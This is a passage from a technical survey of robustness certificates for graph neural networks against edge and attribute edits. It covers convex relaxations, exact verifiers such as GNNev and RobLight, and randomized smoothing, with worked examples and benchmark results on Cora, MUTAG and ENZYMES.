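| 2 | 7.46 | 4.17 | 28.76 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 91.94 | 41.60 | 711.55 | 12.45 |

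Part of this growth comes from the weights, which can amplify any uncertainty. The rest is a loss of precision, because each hidden value is bounded using its own worst-case edit, as if the attacker could reuse the same budget at each node and in each layer.

### Edge deletions as a bilinear program

Zügner and Günnemann followed their attribute certificate with *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations* (2020), which certifies node classification with graph convolutional networks against edge deletions. Finding the worst-case margin means solving a bilinear program, an optimisation problem with products of two unknowns that would be linear if either unknown were fixed. In each product, one unknown is an entry of the normalised adjacency matrix and the other is a hidden value. The hidden values also depend on that matrix, so the two unknowns are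 not independent.

The ReLU envelope from the previous section makes the activations linear, but the products need an envelope of their own. Let $m$ be a matrix entry between 0 and 0.5, $h$ a hidden value between 0 and 4, and $p$ a new variable that stands for $mh$. The tightest linear constraints on $p$ are

$$
p\ge0,\qquad p\ge0.5h+4m-2,\qquad p\le0.5h,\qquad p\le4m .
$$

At $m=0.25$ and $h=2$, the true product is 0.5, but the constraints allow any value from 0 to 1. An optimiser minimising the margin will choose whichever endpoint makes it lower.

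Branch and bound reduces this error by splitting the range of $m$ into [0, 0.25] and [0.25, 0.5] and bounding the margin separately in each half. At the same point, the constraints for the lower half are $p\ge0.25h+4m-1=0.5$ and $p\le0.25h=0.5$, which fix the product at its exact value. The lower of the two bounds holds for the whole problem, and the algorithm keeps splitting the part with the lowest bound. It can stop once every part has a positive bound. If time runs out first, the lowest bound is still valid, but it may be too low to certify robustness.

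Such a certificate is not a full edit-distance guarantee, because the threat set contains no insertions.

### The convex envelope of the margin

Both relaxations so far use a separate envelope for each ReLU and each product, and the errors add up. In *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks*, Jin, Shi and colleagues (2020) instead relax the whole margin at once for graph classification, under limits on the edits at each node and in the whole graph. They use Fenchel biconjugation, which constructs the largest convex function that lies nowhere above a given function.

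Suppose $f(x)$ is the lowest margin an attacker can reach with exactly $x$ edits, with $f(0)=3$, $f(1)=2.5$ and $f(2)=0.5$. For any slope $r$, we can slide a line of that slope upwards until it touches the graph of $f$ from below. The conjugate

$$
f^*(r)=\max_x\,\big(rx-f(x)\big)
$$

gives the position of that line, which is $rx-f^*(r)$. For $r=-1.25$ the three values of $rx-f(x)$ are −3, −3.75 and −3. The maximum is −3, so the line is $3-1.25x$.

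The biconjugate takes the highest of all these lines at each point:

$$
f^{**}(x)=\max_r\,\big(rx-f^*(r)\big).
$$

| Slope $r$ | Line below $f$ | Height at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | $3-2x$ | 1 |
| −1.25 | $3-1.25x$ | 1.75 |
| −1 | $2.5-x$ | 1.5 |

No other slope gives a higher line at $x=1$, so $f^{**}(1)=1.75$, while $f(1)=2.5$. The function $f^{**}$ is convex because it is a maximum of lines. None of these lines rises above $f$, so any minimum of $f^{**}$ is a lower bound on the margin.

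The minimum of $f^{**}$ over the whole range is 0.5, the same as the minimum of $f$, so biconjugation by itself does not loosen the bound. The bound becomes loose when the problem has further constraints that were not used to construct the envelope. For example, if a separate constraint limits the attacker to one edit, the true worst case is 2.5, but minimising the envelope up to $x=1$ gives 1.75.

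For a graph, $x$ becomes the adjacency matrix, and computing the conjugate means finding the worst graph after adding a linear term to the margin. This is tractable for a network with a single message-passing layer that divides by each node's own degree. The margin of the pooled output is then a sum with one term per node, and each term depends on only one row of the matrix. If the only limits are on individual rows, each row can be optimized separately. The global budget and the symmetry requirement couple the rows, and constraints of this kind can leave a gap. With more layers, the terms no longer separate by row, and the conjugate becomes much harder to compute. Certificates for transport distances use the same envelope with a different constraint on the edited graph.

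### Policy iteration for PageRank models

Some models avoid the repeated products by using the edges in only one place. In personalized propagation of neural predictions, an ordinary neural network first computes class scores for each node from its own attributes. A random walk then follows the edges from the target node, stopping with a fixed probability at each step. The target's final score is the average of all nodes' scores, weighted by the probability that the walk stops at each node. These weights are the target's personalized PageRank.

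For a fixed rival class, let $r_v$ be the margin in the first network's scores at node $v$, and let $V(v)$ be the final margin of a walk that starts at $v$. If the walk continues with probability $\alpha$, then

$$
V(v)=(1-\alpha)\,r_v+\alpha\cdot\text{average of }V(u)\text{ over the neighbours }u\text{ of }v .
$$

Bojchevski and Günnemann, in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019), treat the attacker's problem as a Markov decision process, in which someone makes a choice in each state to minimise a long-run average. The states are the nodes, and the choice at each node is which of its outgoing edges to edit. If the only limits are local budgets for each node, policy iteration solves the problem exactly:

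1. Solve the linear equations for $V$ on the current graph.
2. At every node, make the permitted edits that lower the average of $V$ over its neighbours the most.
3. Repeat until no edit changes.

Take three nodes $t$, $a$ and $b$, each with outgoing edges to the other two. Let $\alpha=0.5$ and let the initial margins be 1, 2 and −1. The attacker may delete one outgoing edge at each node.

| Graph | $V(t)$ | $V(a)$ | $V(b)$ |
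|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| After one round of edits | 0.33 | 0.83 | −0.33 |

In the first round each node drops its neighbour with the higher $V$, so $t$ and $a$ keep only their edges to $b$, and $b$ keeps only its edge to $t$. With the new values every node would make the same choice, so the algorithm stops. The margin at $t$ is at least 0.33 on all 27 permitted graphs, so $t$ is certified against this rival class. The same run gives the exact worst case for $a$ and $b$, because an edit that lowers $V$ at one node never raises it at another.

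A global budget breaks this independence. If the attacker may delete only one edge in the whole graph, the best choice at $b$ depends on whether the attacker has already used that deletion at $t$. The problem then needs a relaxation, and Hojny and colleagues note that the guarantees become looser. A simple fallback is to ignore the global budget, which is safe because the local bound covers a larger set of graphs. In the example, one deletion anywhere can lower the margin at $t$ to 0.44 at worst, so the local bound of 0.33 is valid but pessimistic.

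The local version can therefore still certify an edit-distance ball. Flipping at most $k$ edges in total changes at most $k$ edges at any node, so a certificate that allows edits to any node pair, with a local budget of $k$ at every node, covers every graph within $k$ flips and, by equivariance, its relabelled copies. The bound is even looser for an undirected graph, because the attacker in the decision process may delete an edge in one direction and keep it in the other.

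### Why exact answers are possible

Like any other fixed-label certificate, an exact verifier avoids the intractability of graph edit distance because it never has to match the nodes of two graphs.

The remaining problem is still hard in the worst case. Lu and colleagues prove this by a reduction from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given target. For the list 3, 5, 6 and the target 9, the reduction uses a central node with four neighbours, whose attributes are 3, 5, 6 and −9. A small fixed network adds up the attributes of the remaining neighbours and uses two ReLUs to compute the absolute value of the total, which is the score of class 2. The score of class 1 is always ½. On the unedited graph the total is 5, so the network predicts class 2. The attacker may delete up to three of the four edges, and the prediction changes only if the remaining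 attributes add up to 0. Deleting the edge to the neighbour with attribute 5 does this, since $3+6=9$. A fast exact verifier could therefore be used to solve subset sum quickly.

The proof does not rule out verifiers that are fast on the graphs people use in practice. On Cora, a node has two incoming edges on average, so a few layers of message passing often involve only a small part of the graph. A verifier can also discard many edited graphs at once if a bound shows that none of them changes the predicted class.

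### Exact verification by integer programming

Hojny and colleagues pass the whole problem to a solver of the kind that also computes exact edit distances. A 0/1 variable $e$ for each editable edge says whether the edge is present. A new variable $p$ stands for the message $eh$, where $h$ is the sender's hidden value. If $h$ lies between −1 and 4, the constraints are

$$
-e\le p\le4e,\qquad h-4(1-e)\le p\le h+(1-e).
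$$

The constraints force $p=0$ when $e=0$ and $p=h$ when $e=1$. They are the same constraints as in the bilinear program, but are exact here because $e$ can only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU also gets a 0/1 variable, and the edit budgets are linear constraints. A solution with a negative margin is an attack, and a proof that no such solution exists is a certificate.

As in the solvers for GED, $e$ can take fractional values during the search, which loosens the constraints. At $e=0.5$ and $h=1$, $p can be anything from −0.5 to 1.5. Tighter bounds on $h$ shrink this range, so interval bounds matter even for an exact method. In one example with a budget of three edits at a node, the simple rule gives [−9, 9] and the budget-aware rule gives [−4, 9]. After the solver has fixed four edges, two of which use up budget, recomputing the bounds gives [−1, 4].

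On ENZYMES, a collection of protein graphs with 33 nodes on average, the budget-aware rule reduced the average time of the open-source solver SCIP from 606 to 231 seconds. Recomputing the bounds during the search gave no further improvement on average. The commercial solver Gurobi took 75 seconds with the budget-aware rule. It certified 3,548 of 5,915 instances within two hours, found attacks on 2,347 and left 20 undecided.

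The networks had three message-passing layers of width 16. The attacker could insert and delete edges, with a global budget of 1% to 10% of the number of edges. The local budgets were strict: a node with the highest degree in its graph could have two edits, a node with one edge fewer could have one, and all other nodes could have none. An edit counts toward the local budgets of both nodes it involves, so the attacker could not edit most node pairs, and these results are far from a guarantee for all graphs within a given edit distance.

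Calling the results "exact" also assumes that the solver makes no numerical errors. Hojny and colleagues excluded 85 of 6,000 instances on ENZYMES and 291 of 1,880 on MUTAG, a collection of small molecules, because their solver variants disagreed on them. Lu and colleagues avoided the Gurobi version of this tool because it can report that no attack exists when there is one, which would be a false certificate.

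### Adding one layer at a time

GNNev, a verifier by Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), first encodes only the last layer and lets that layer's inputs take any values within their interval bounds. If no attack exists even under this relaxation, the prediction is robust and the verifier stops. Otherwise it adds the layer before, keeps what the solver has already derived, and solves again. The answer is exact once all the layers are encoded. Stopping early saves the most work in node classification, because each earlier layer brings in a larger neighbourhood.

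For mean aggregation, GNNev adds a variable for the node's degree and requires that the degree times the mean equal the sum of the messages.

The following results are for edge deletions in three-layer networks with sum aggregation, width 32 and a time limit of 300 seconds.

| Deletions allowed | Cora, certified | Cora, attacked | ENZYMES, certified | ENZYMES, attacked | ENZYMES, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
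| 1 | 93.9% | 6.1% | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 88.8% | 11.2% | 66.5% | 16.0% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 16.6% | 7.2% | 18.2% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 83.1% | 16.9% | 1.5% | 33.5% | 65.0% |
| 50 | 83.1% | 16.9% | 0.3% | 90.3% | 9.3% |

GNNev settled every task on Cora, taking 5 to 8 seconds per node on average. On ENZYMES, tasks were left undecided only when they ran out of time. The share of undecided tasks is highest at medium budgets, where there are already many combinations of deletions but an attack is often still hard to find.

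These figures overstate robustness because the test considered only one rival class per prediction, to match the tool of Hojny and colleagues. Lu and colleagues measured the difference on four-layer networks with sum aggregation. Across budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions on Cora, 84% of tasks were robust against one fixed rival class and 63% against all rival classes.

GNNev can also verify the full condition. One of its case studies used a graph neural network with mean aggregation to detect fraud in Amazon, a network of reviewers. Changing only the recorded length of a username to a value between 1 and 10 changed the prediction for 29.1% of the sampled nodes.

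### Searching over edges without a general solver

RobLight, which Lu and colleagues published two months after GNNev, does not use a general-purpose solver. It marks every editable edge as undecided and repeats a short test:

1. Set all undecided edges as they are in the original graph and run the network. If the class has changed, this graph is an attack.
2. Otherwise compute interval bounds that allow for every setting of the undecided edges. If the predicted class wins throughout, no attack exists in this branch.
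3. If neither test settles the matter, pick an undecided edge and search two branches, one in which it stays as it was and one in which it flips and uses one unit of the budget.

Each test takes much less computation than a call to a solver. After an edge changes, RobLight recomputes only the affected hidden values, and it chooses edges near the target node first. With sum aggregation, these and the other optimisations reduced the average time from 5.1 seconds to 0.002 seconds on the Cora instances that all versions could solve. Adding the budget to the interval bounds made almost no difference, although it had helped SCIP considerably.

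The comparison with GNNev used four-layer networks of width 32, all rival classes, and budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions. On Cora this gives 10,832 tasks.

| Aggregation | RobLight, solved | RobLight, average time | GNNev, solved | GNNev, average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10,826 | 0.22 s | 8,122 | 23.27 s |
| Maximum | 10,813 | 0.36 s | 7,092 | 93.64 s |
| Mean | 10,832 | 0.11 s | 7,473 | 24.00 s |

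The times are averages over solved tasks only, so they understate the difference. GNNev still has two advantages. It handles attribute edits, which RobLight does not, and it uses integer programming, which can produce a proof record that a separate program can check. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska point out that RobLight cannot produce such a record. The record has some value, given the disagreements between solvers.

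RobLight can also compute the true radius of a prediction. For the sum network on Cora, 21.4% of nodes change class after a single well-chosen deletion. Another 12.9% withstand one deletion but not two, and 53.4% kept their class at every budget searched. The search exceeded its ten-minute limit for only 17 of the 2,708 nodes. The largest finite radius across all datasets and aggregation functions was 11.

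The experiments on graph classification come closest to an edit-distance guarantee. The attacker could insert or delete an edge between any two nodes, and some runs set the local budget equal to the global one, which makes the local budget redundant. A certificate from such a run with a budget of 5 covers every graph that up to five edge edits and any relabelling can produce. For a molecule with 18 atoms, that includes 654 million ways of making exactly five edge edits.

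Few predictions earned such a certificate. Over all six combinations of budgets, with four layers, sum aggregation and a limit of ten minutes, the results were:

| Collection | Tasks | Certified | Attacked | Undecided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 1,128 | 5.1% | 94.9% | 0% | 0.14 s |
| ENZYMES | 3,600 | 4.4% | 94.3% | 1.2% | 3.66 s |

Because the method is exact, the low certified shares mean that the networks are fragile. A tighter relaxation would not raise these shares, though robust training might.

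### Where exact verification stops

RobLight's search can take up to $2^{|F|+1}-1$ tests for $|F|$ editable edges. On the solved Cora instances with sum aggregation, the exponent averaged 0.29 times its worst-case value. At that ratio, 40 editable edges would require about 3,800 tests instead of two trillion, but 100 would require about 660 million, which would take almost an hour at the measured 0.005 milliseconds per test.

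Deeper and wider networks are also harder to certify. Each added layer brings in more nodes and loosens the interval bounds. Lu and colleagues knew of no exact results for networks larger than four layers of width 32. Graph classification is harder than node classification at the same depth, because every node contributes to the output.

Insertion is the main obstacle for large networks. GNNev accepts any set of editable node pairs, but its insertion tests on Cora, Citeseer, Amazon and Yelp let the attacker add only one randomly chosen incoming edge at each node. Even so, GNNev left 152 tasks unsolved on Citeseer with maximum aggregation and a budget of 10. A certificate for edit distance on Cora would have to allow insertions between all pairs of its 2,708 nodes.

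## Randomized smoothing with edge noise

Exact verifiers have so far handled networks of up to four layers, and they allow insertions between all pairs of nodes only on small graphs. Randomized smoothing avoids both limits because it doesn't need to know how the network works internally. It replaces the model with one that takes a vote over the original model's predictions on many noisy copies of the input graph, and it certifies the result of the vote.

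### The smoothed model

Let $\phi(A)$ be a random graph that results from flipping each node pair of $A$ independently with probability $p$. A flip removes an existing edge or adds a missing one. The smoothed model $g$ returns the class that the base model $f$ predicts most often on such graphs:

$$
g(A)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big(f(\phi(A))=c\big).
$$

The probability of the winning class is its vote share. In node classification, each node has its own vote share, and the same noisy graphs are used for all nodes.

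If an attacker edits $A$ into $A'$, the noise produces the same graphs with different probabilities, so the vote share changes. A certificate needs a bound on how far the vote share can fall. This bound must hold for any base model, since smoothing treats $f$ as a black box.

### The likelihood-ratio certificate

For a noisy graph $Z$, the likelihood ratio is $\Pr(\phi(A)=Z)/\Pr(\phi(A')=Z)$. Node pairs on which $A$ and $A'$ agree contribute the same factor to both probabilities. These factors cancel, so the ratio depends only on the edited pairs.

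If $p=0.2$ and $A'$ differs from $A$ by a single edit, the noise around $A$ leaves the edited pair unchanged with probability 0.8, and the noise around $A'$ flips it back to its state in $A$ with probability 0.2. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 4 for every noisy graph that agrees with $A$ on this pair and 1/4 for all the others.

Suppose class $c$ has a vote share of 0.95 around $A$. In the worst case, $f$ predicts $c$ on all the graphs with ratio 4, which have total probability 0.8 around $A$ but only 0.2 around $A'$. The remaining 0.15 comes from graphs with ratio 1/4, which are four times as likely around $A'$, so they contribute 0.6 to the vote share there. The vote share after the edit is therefore at least $0.2+0.6=0.80$. This is still a majority, so the prediction is certified for one edit.

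With two edits there are three groups of noisy graphs.

| Edited pairs that the noise around $A$ flips | Probability around $A$ | Probability around $A'$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1/16 |

A share of 0.95 now consists of the whole first group and 0.31 from the second, which leaves only $0.04+0.31=0.35$ around $A'$. To keep more than half the votes, class $c$ needs the first two groups, which contribute 0.36, and more than 0.14 from the third. That costs $0.14/16=0.00875$ around $A$, so the original share must exceed 0.96875. The required share rises quickly towards 1:

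| Edits | Vote share needed at $p=0.2$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.96875 |
| 3 | 0.9922 |
| 4 | 0.9928 |
| 5 | 0.9970 |

Filling the groups in order of their ratio applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, use the lemma to prove that the resulting radius is tight, meaning that for any larger number of edits, some base model with the same vote shares loses its majority or ties.

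In the one-edit example, the worst-case model checks a particular numbered pair of nodes and predicts $c$ whenever that pair is unchanged. Invariant models, which an edit-distance guarantee requires, can't do this, so the bound may be pessimistic for them. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest using known symmetries to obtain stronger smoothing guarantees, as earlier work did for point clouds.

The size of the graph does not appear in these calculations. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) uses this by grouping noisy graphs only according to what happens to the edited pairs, which gives $r+1$ groups for $r$ edits. An earlier method had up to $(d+1)^2$ groups for an input with $d$ entries. On images with 256 brightness levels, the new grouping gave the same certificates in 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days.

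With more than two classes, the winner can stay ahead without a majority. Suppose the winner has 0.85 of the votes, the runner-up has 0.05, and further classes split the rest. After one edit at $p=0.2$, the winner keeps at least $0.2+4\times0.05=0.40$, and the runner-up reaches at most $4\times0.05=0.20$. Wang and colleagues write that the certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues is tight only for two classes, but the earlier paper also derives a multi-class version and uses it in its experiments.

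### Estimating the vote share

A graph with 20 nodes has $2^{190}$ possible noisy versions, so we have to estimate the vote share from a sample. Bojchevski and colleagues draw 1,000 noisy graphs to find the winning class and a million more to bound its share. They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower bound exceeds the true share with probability at most $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues bound the shares of all $C$ classes at once, with an error probability of $\alpha/C$ for each.

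If all $N$ sampled votes go to one class, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that class's true share is $\alpha^{1/N}$, because a smaller share would make a unanimous sample less likely than $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.001$ and $p=0.2$, this bound limits the certified radius even when no votes go to another class.

| Votes, all for one class | Lower bound on the share | Certified edits |
|---|---|---|
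| 100 | 0.933 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 11 |

A certificate from smoothing can therefore be false, unlike one from a correct exact verifier. At $\alpha=0.01$, up to ten in every 1,000 predictions may on average have a bound that is too high. Not all of these lead to false certificates, since the true share may still be large enough. Setting $\alpha=0.00001$ for each prediction gives 99% confidence that no bound among 1,000 is too high.

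The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed model, which uses exact vote shares, but a deployed model has to estimate them by sampling noisy graphs. If an attack reduces the correct class's share to 0.51 and there is only one other class, a vote over 1,000 noisy graphs still gives the other class more votes about a quarter of the time. A larger sample reduces this risk, as does abstaining when the vote is close.

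### Separate noise for insertions and deletions

Equal flip probabilities do not suit sparse graphs. In the version of Cora-ML that Bojchevski and colleagues used, a node has about six neighbours and about 2,800 non-neighbours. At $p=0.01$, the noise would give it 28 random neighbours on average, while removing each existing edge only 1% of the time.

Their sparsity-aware noise adds a missing edge with probability $p_+$ and deletes an existing one with probability $p_-$. The certificate then covers pairs $(r_a,r_d)$, meaning up to $r_a$ insertions together with up to $r_d$ deletions. As before, noisy graphs fall into groups according to the number $q$ of edited pairs that the noise around $A$ flips. All graphs in a group have the ratio

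$$
\eta_q=\left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a}\left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d}\left(\frac{p_+\,p_-}{(1-p_+)(1-p_-)}\right)^{q}.
$$

$q$ is enough even though the noise treats edges and non-edges differently. For a pair that the attacker joined, the ratio is $(1-p_+)/p_-$ if the noisy graph has no edge there and $p_+/(1-p_-)$ if it has one. For a pair that the attacker separated, the ratio is $(1-p_-)/p_+$ with an edge and $p_-/(1-p_+)$ without. In both cases a flip multiplies the ratio by the fraction in the last bracket of the formula, so only the number of flips matters. There are $r_a+r_d+1$ groups, and the rest of the calculation is the same as with equal probabilities.

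Schuchardt and colleagues used $p_+=0.001$ and $p_-=0.8$ for edges. At these values the required vote shares are:

| Edits | Insertions only | Deletions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.679 |
| 3 | 0.974 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.794 |

Certifying ten deletions requires a share of 0.946, less than certifying three insertions does. Insertions are harder to certify because one noisy copy in five of the perturbed graph still contains an inserted edge, while the noise around $A$ almost never produces that edge. Deletions are easier because the noise around $A$ usually removes the deleted edge anyway. Even a million unanimous votes with $\alpha=0.01$ certify only 12 insertions at these settings.

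Separate probabilities clearly help with attribute edits, where the data are also sparse. Bojchevski and colleagues measured the largest number of deletions they could certify for a graph convolutional network with no insertions, and the largest number of insertions with no deletions, each averaged over nodes. They chose 0.1 as the single flip probability because higher values reduced accuracy too much.

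| Noise on attributes | Deletions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|
| $p_+=0.1,\ p_-=0.1$ | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| $p_+=0.01,\ p_-=0.6$ | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| $p_+=0.01,\ p_-=0.8$ | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| $p_+=0,\ p_-=0.8$ | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The last row uses noise that only deletes entries. If an attacker inserts $k$ entries, the noise removes all of them with probability $p_-^k$, and what remains has the same distribution as before the attack. A class with vote share $s$ therefore keeps at least $s\,p_-^k$, which is the best possible bound without further knowledge of the model. At $p_-=0.8$, the bound for a unanimous vote is 0.512 after three insertions and 0.41, below one half, after four, so no prediction can be certified against more than three insertions.

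Bojchevski and colleagues argue that a certificate for edge deletions is sometimes the useful one. If an attacker has already added edges, the clean graph is a few deletions away from the one we observe. A deletion certificate at the observed graph then proves that the clean graph would have received the same prediction. The certificate does not help if the observed graph is clean and an attacker adds edges later.

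A single certificate can also cover both edges and attributes, with separate noise for each. The four radii then give $(r_a^A+r_d^A+1)(r_a^X+r_d^X+1)$ groups, where the superscript $A$ marks edges and $X$ marks attributes. In tests on Cora-ML, the joint certificates were slightly worse than those for one type of edit.

### From certified pairs to weighted edit distance

Let an insertion cost $c^+$ and a deletion $c^-$. With a total budget $B$, the attacker can choose any pair that satisfies

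$$
c^+r_a+c^-r_d\le B .
$$

A prediction is robust at weighted distance $B$ if every such pair has a certificate. Since allowing more edits never makes certification easier, we only need to find the pair with the smallest weighted distance that has no certificate. The prediction is robust at every smaller distance.

Take a vote share of 0.95 at $p_+=0.001$ and $p_-=0.8$. With no insertions, the certificate covers up to ten deletions. It covers nine alongside one insertion and six alongside two, but it never covers three insertions. The certified budgets for whole-number costs are then:

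| Insertion cost | Deletion cost | Cheapest edits without a certificate | Certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 insertions, cost 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 insertions, cost 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 deletions, cost 11 | 10 |

This guarantee holds for fixed node labels. If the smoothed model is equivariant, the equivalence proved earlier extends the guarantee to weighted graph edit distance. The direction of the edits matters when insertions and deletions have different weights, because an insertion when going from $A$ to $A'$ is a deletion when going from $A'$ to $A$.

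### When smoothing preserves equivariance

Schuchardt and colleagues prove that the smoothed model is equivariant if the base model, the noise distribution and the voting rule all commute with relabelling. An equivariant base model alone is not enough, because the noise or the vote could still depend on node numbers. For the noise, commuting with relabelling means that relabelling a graph and then adding noise gives the same distribution as adding noise and then relabelling.

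Independent edge flips meet this condition, including sparsity-aware ones. Let a permutation matrix $P$ move node $v$ to position $\pi(v)$.

1. The pair $\{\pi(i),\pi(j)\}$ in $PAP^{\top}$ has an edge exactly when $\{i,j\}$ has one in $A$. The flip probability depends only on whether there is an edge, so it is the same for both pairs.
2. All flips are independent. The probability of a whole noisy graph is therefore a product over pairs, and relabelling only changes the order of the factors. It follows that $\phi(PAP^{\top})$ has the same distribution as $P\phi(A)P^{\top}$.
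3. The base model is equivariant, so its class for node $\pi(v)$ on $PZP^{\top}$ is its class for $v$ on $Z$. Node $\pi(v)$ then has the same vote shares around $PAP^{\top}$ as $v$ has around $A$.
4. The vote picks the most frequent class for each node separately, so $g(PAP^{\top})_{\pi(v)}=g(A)_v$. Any rule for breaking ties must depend only on the classes.

The node attributes move with their nodes throughout, and the same argument holds for noise that flips attributes independently. For a graph classifier, the output in the last two steps is a single class, which does not change.

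Step 1 fails if the noise depends on node numbers. Suppose the graph is the path 1-2-3-4 and the node classifier is the one from the earlier example, which labels a node "inner" if its output is at least 1.05. Suppose also that the noise flips only the pair {2,4}, with probability 0.6. On this path a flip inserts an edge and raises node 2's output from 1.075 to 1.181, so node 2 is "inner" in every vote. If the nodes are renamed so that the path runs 2-4-1-3, the old node 2 becomes node 4, and the pair {2,4} is the edge that joins it to the end of the path. The noise deletes this edge 60% of the time, which lowers the node's output to 0.908, so the majority vote is "end". The smoothed prediction has changed, even though the graph is the same and the base model is equivariant.

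Flip probabilities may depend on the graph itself. For example, noise can delete more edges at high-degree nodes and still commute with relabelling. The likelihood ratio is then harder to compute, because an edit also changes the flip probabilities of neighbouring pairs.

### Results on Cora-ML and MUTAG

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the weighted certificate for edge edits on Cora-ML, using a two-layer graph convolutional network, $p_+=0.001$, $p_-=0.8$ and a million samples. Weighting insertions more heavily considerably increased certified accuracy at the same budget, but weighting deletions more heavily had almost no effect. The standard deviation over five runs stayed below 2.1 percentage points. The pattern was the same with other architectures and on the Citeseer graph.

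As in their attribute experiment, they take this as a sign that the model is less robust to insertions. The smoothing results add little support for that, because a certificate of this kind depends only on the vote shares, the noise and the costs. At these flip probabilities, every vote share certifies at least as many deletions as insertions, however the network responds to either. The example above shows the same pattern without a network, since a higher insertion cost raises the budget from 2 to 10 and a higher deletion cost leaves it at 2.

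The same caution applies to Bojchevski and colleagues' finding that edge insertions are the hardest edits to certify. They point out that most nodes have few neighbours, so adding a few edges to nodes of another class can easily mislead the model. That may be true, and it would lower the vote shares, but the noise alone already makes insertions harder to certify.

Smoothing is also hard to compare with the earlier certificates, because it certifies the smoothed classifier rather than the original model. Bojchevski and colleagues compared smoothed classifiers with the unsmoothed versions. On Cora-ML, smoothing did slightly better than Zügner and Günnemann's convex relaxation for attribute deletions and worse for attribute insertions. In a test on 50 nodes, it certified considerably more nodes than the PageRank certificate for edge deletions with a global budget.

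For graph classification, Wang and colleagues tested a graph isomorphism network, a message-passing model with sum aggregation, on MUTAG, a set of 188 small molecules. The attacker could flip any node pair, so the certificates extend to edit distance if the smoothed model is invariant. With 50,000 samples, certified accuracy was 0.45 at both five and ten edges and 0.40 at fifteen.

These results are weaker than they look. MUTAG has two classes, so a model that always returns the more common class in the test set is right at least half the time, with an unlimited certified radius. The test set was 10% of the collection, so the drop from 0.45 to 0.40 represents about one molecule.

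The noise explains much of this. The default flip probability was 0.3. An 18-atom molecule has 153 node pairs, and if 20 of these are bonds, the noise deletes six bonds and adds 40 false ones on average. At this flip probability, a certificate for five edits needs 97.1% of the votes, and one for fifteen needs 99.94%. Few models that depend on the bonds could be that consistent on graphs this noisy. Wang and colleagues note that in the extreme case, a flip probability of 0.5, certified accuracy does not fall with the budget, because the noisy graph contains no information about the original edges.

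Bojchevski and colleagues also smoothed a graph isomorphism network on MUTAG, with $p_+=0.2$ and $p_-=0.4$, and report certifying a high share of graphs against both insertions and deletions. That share includes incorrect predictions, so it does not measure how much the noise reduced accuracy.

Wang and colleagues report certified accuracies of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.49 for node classification on Cora with 5, 10 and 15 changed edges. These results are not an edit-distance guarantee, because the attacker may change only edges at the node under test.

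### The loss of accuracy

Bojchevski and colleagues found that attribute noise did little harm to accuracy on Cora-ML, which varied by at most 2% across their settings. Some attribute noise even improved accuracy, much as randomly dropping inputs does in training. Accuracy fell as they added more edge noise.

Schuchardt and colleagues' version of Cora-ML has 2,708 nodes and 5,278 undirected edges. If the noise acts once on each undirected pair of nodes, with $p_+=0.001$ and $p_-=0.8$, it keeps about 1,056 of these edges and adds about 3,660, so more than three quarters of the edges in a noisy graph were added by the noise. Lowering $p_+$ would help accuracy but reduce the number of edge insertions that can be certified.

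Training the base model on noisy graphs makes its votes more consistent. Bojchevski and colleagues found that this worked better than training on clean graphs at every setting they tried. Averaging several noisy copies in each training step, which had helped image classifiers, did not help further. They suggest this is because one flip in a graph can affect the predictions for many nodes.

Smoothing can also use some knowledge of the model. In 2022, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues introduced message-interception smoothing, which certifies message-passing networks against attackers who control all the attributes of a few nodes. The method randomly deletes edges and replaces the attributes of random nodes with a placeholder. An attacker's node can influence the target only if its attributes are not replaced and at least one path from it to the target remains.

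Suppose the attacker controls a node two edges from the target, connected to it by a single path. Each edge survives with probability 0.7, and the node keeps its attributes with probability 0.5, so its message reaches the target with probability $0.5\times0.7^2=0.245$. In all other cases the target's prediction is the same with and without the attack, so a vote share of 0.95 falls to 0.705 at worst, however many attributes the attacker changes. Nodes further away have less influence, which the black-box certificate cannot take into account. In terms of edit distance, this guarantee counts replacing all of a node's attributes as one edit and allows no edge edits. It also holds for relabelled graphs because the noise is applied to all nodes in the same way.

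*AuditVotes* (2025) instead adds a step that tries to repair each noisy graph before the base model classifies it, and a filter that discards votes that appear unreliable. The certificate stays valid with the repair step because the step comes after the noise and so counts as part of the base model. Discarded votes can be counted as votes for an extra class that is never allowed to win, and the winner and runner-up are then compared as before. For an edit-distance guarantee, both the repair step and the filter must also commute with relabelling. A repair step that scores each edge by the similarity of its end nodes' attributes meets this condition, but one that looks up edges in a stored list of node numbers does not.

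## Voting over fixed parts of the graph

A vote over a fixed set of subgraphs can be counted exactly, so its certificate holds with certainty. Smoothing has to estimate its vote shares because it draws noisy graphs at random. *GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) develops a vote over fixed subgraphs for graph classification, and *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) extends it to node classification and to more kinds of edit.

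### One vote per group

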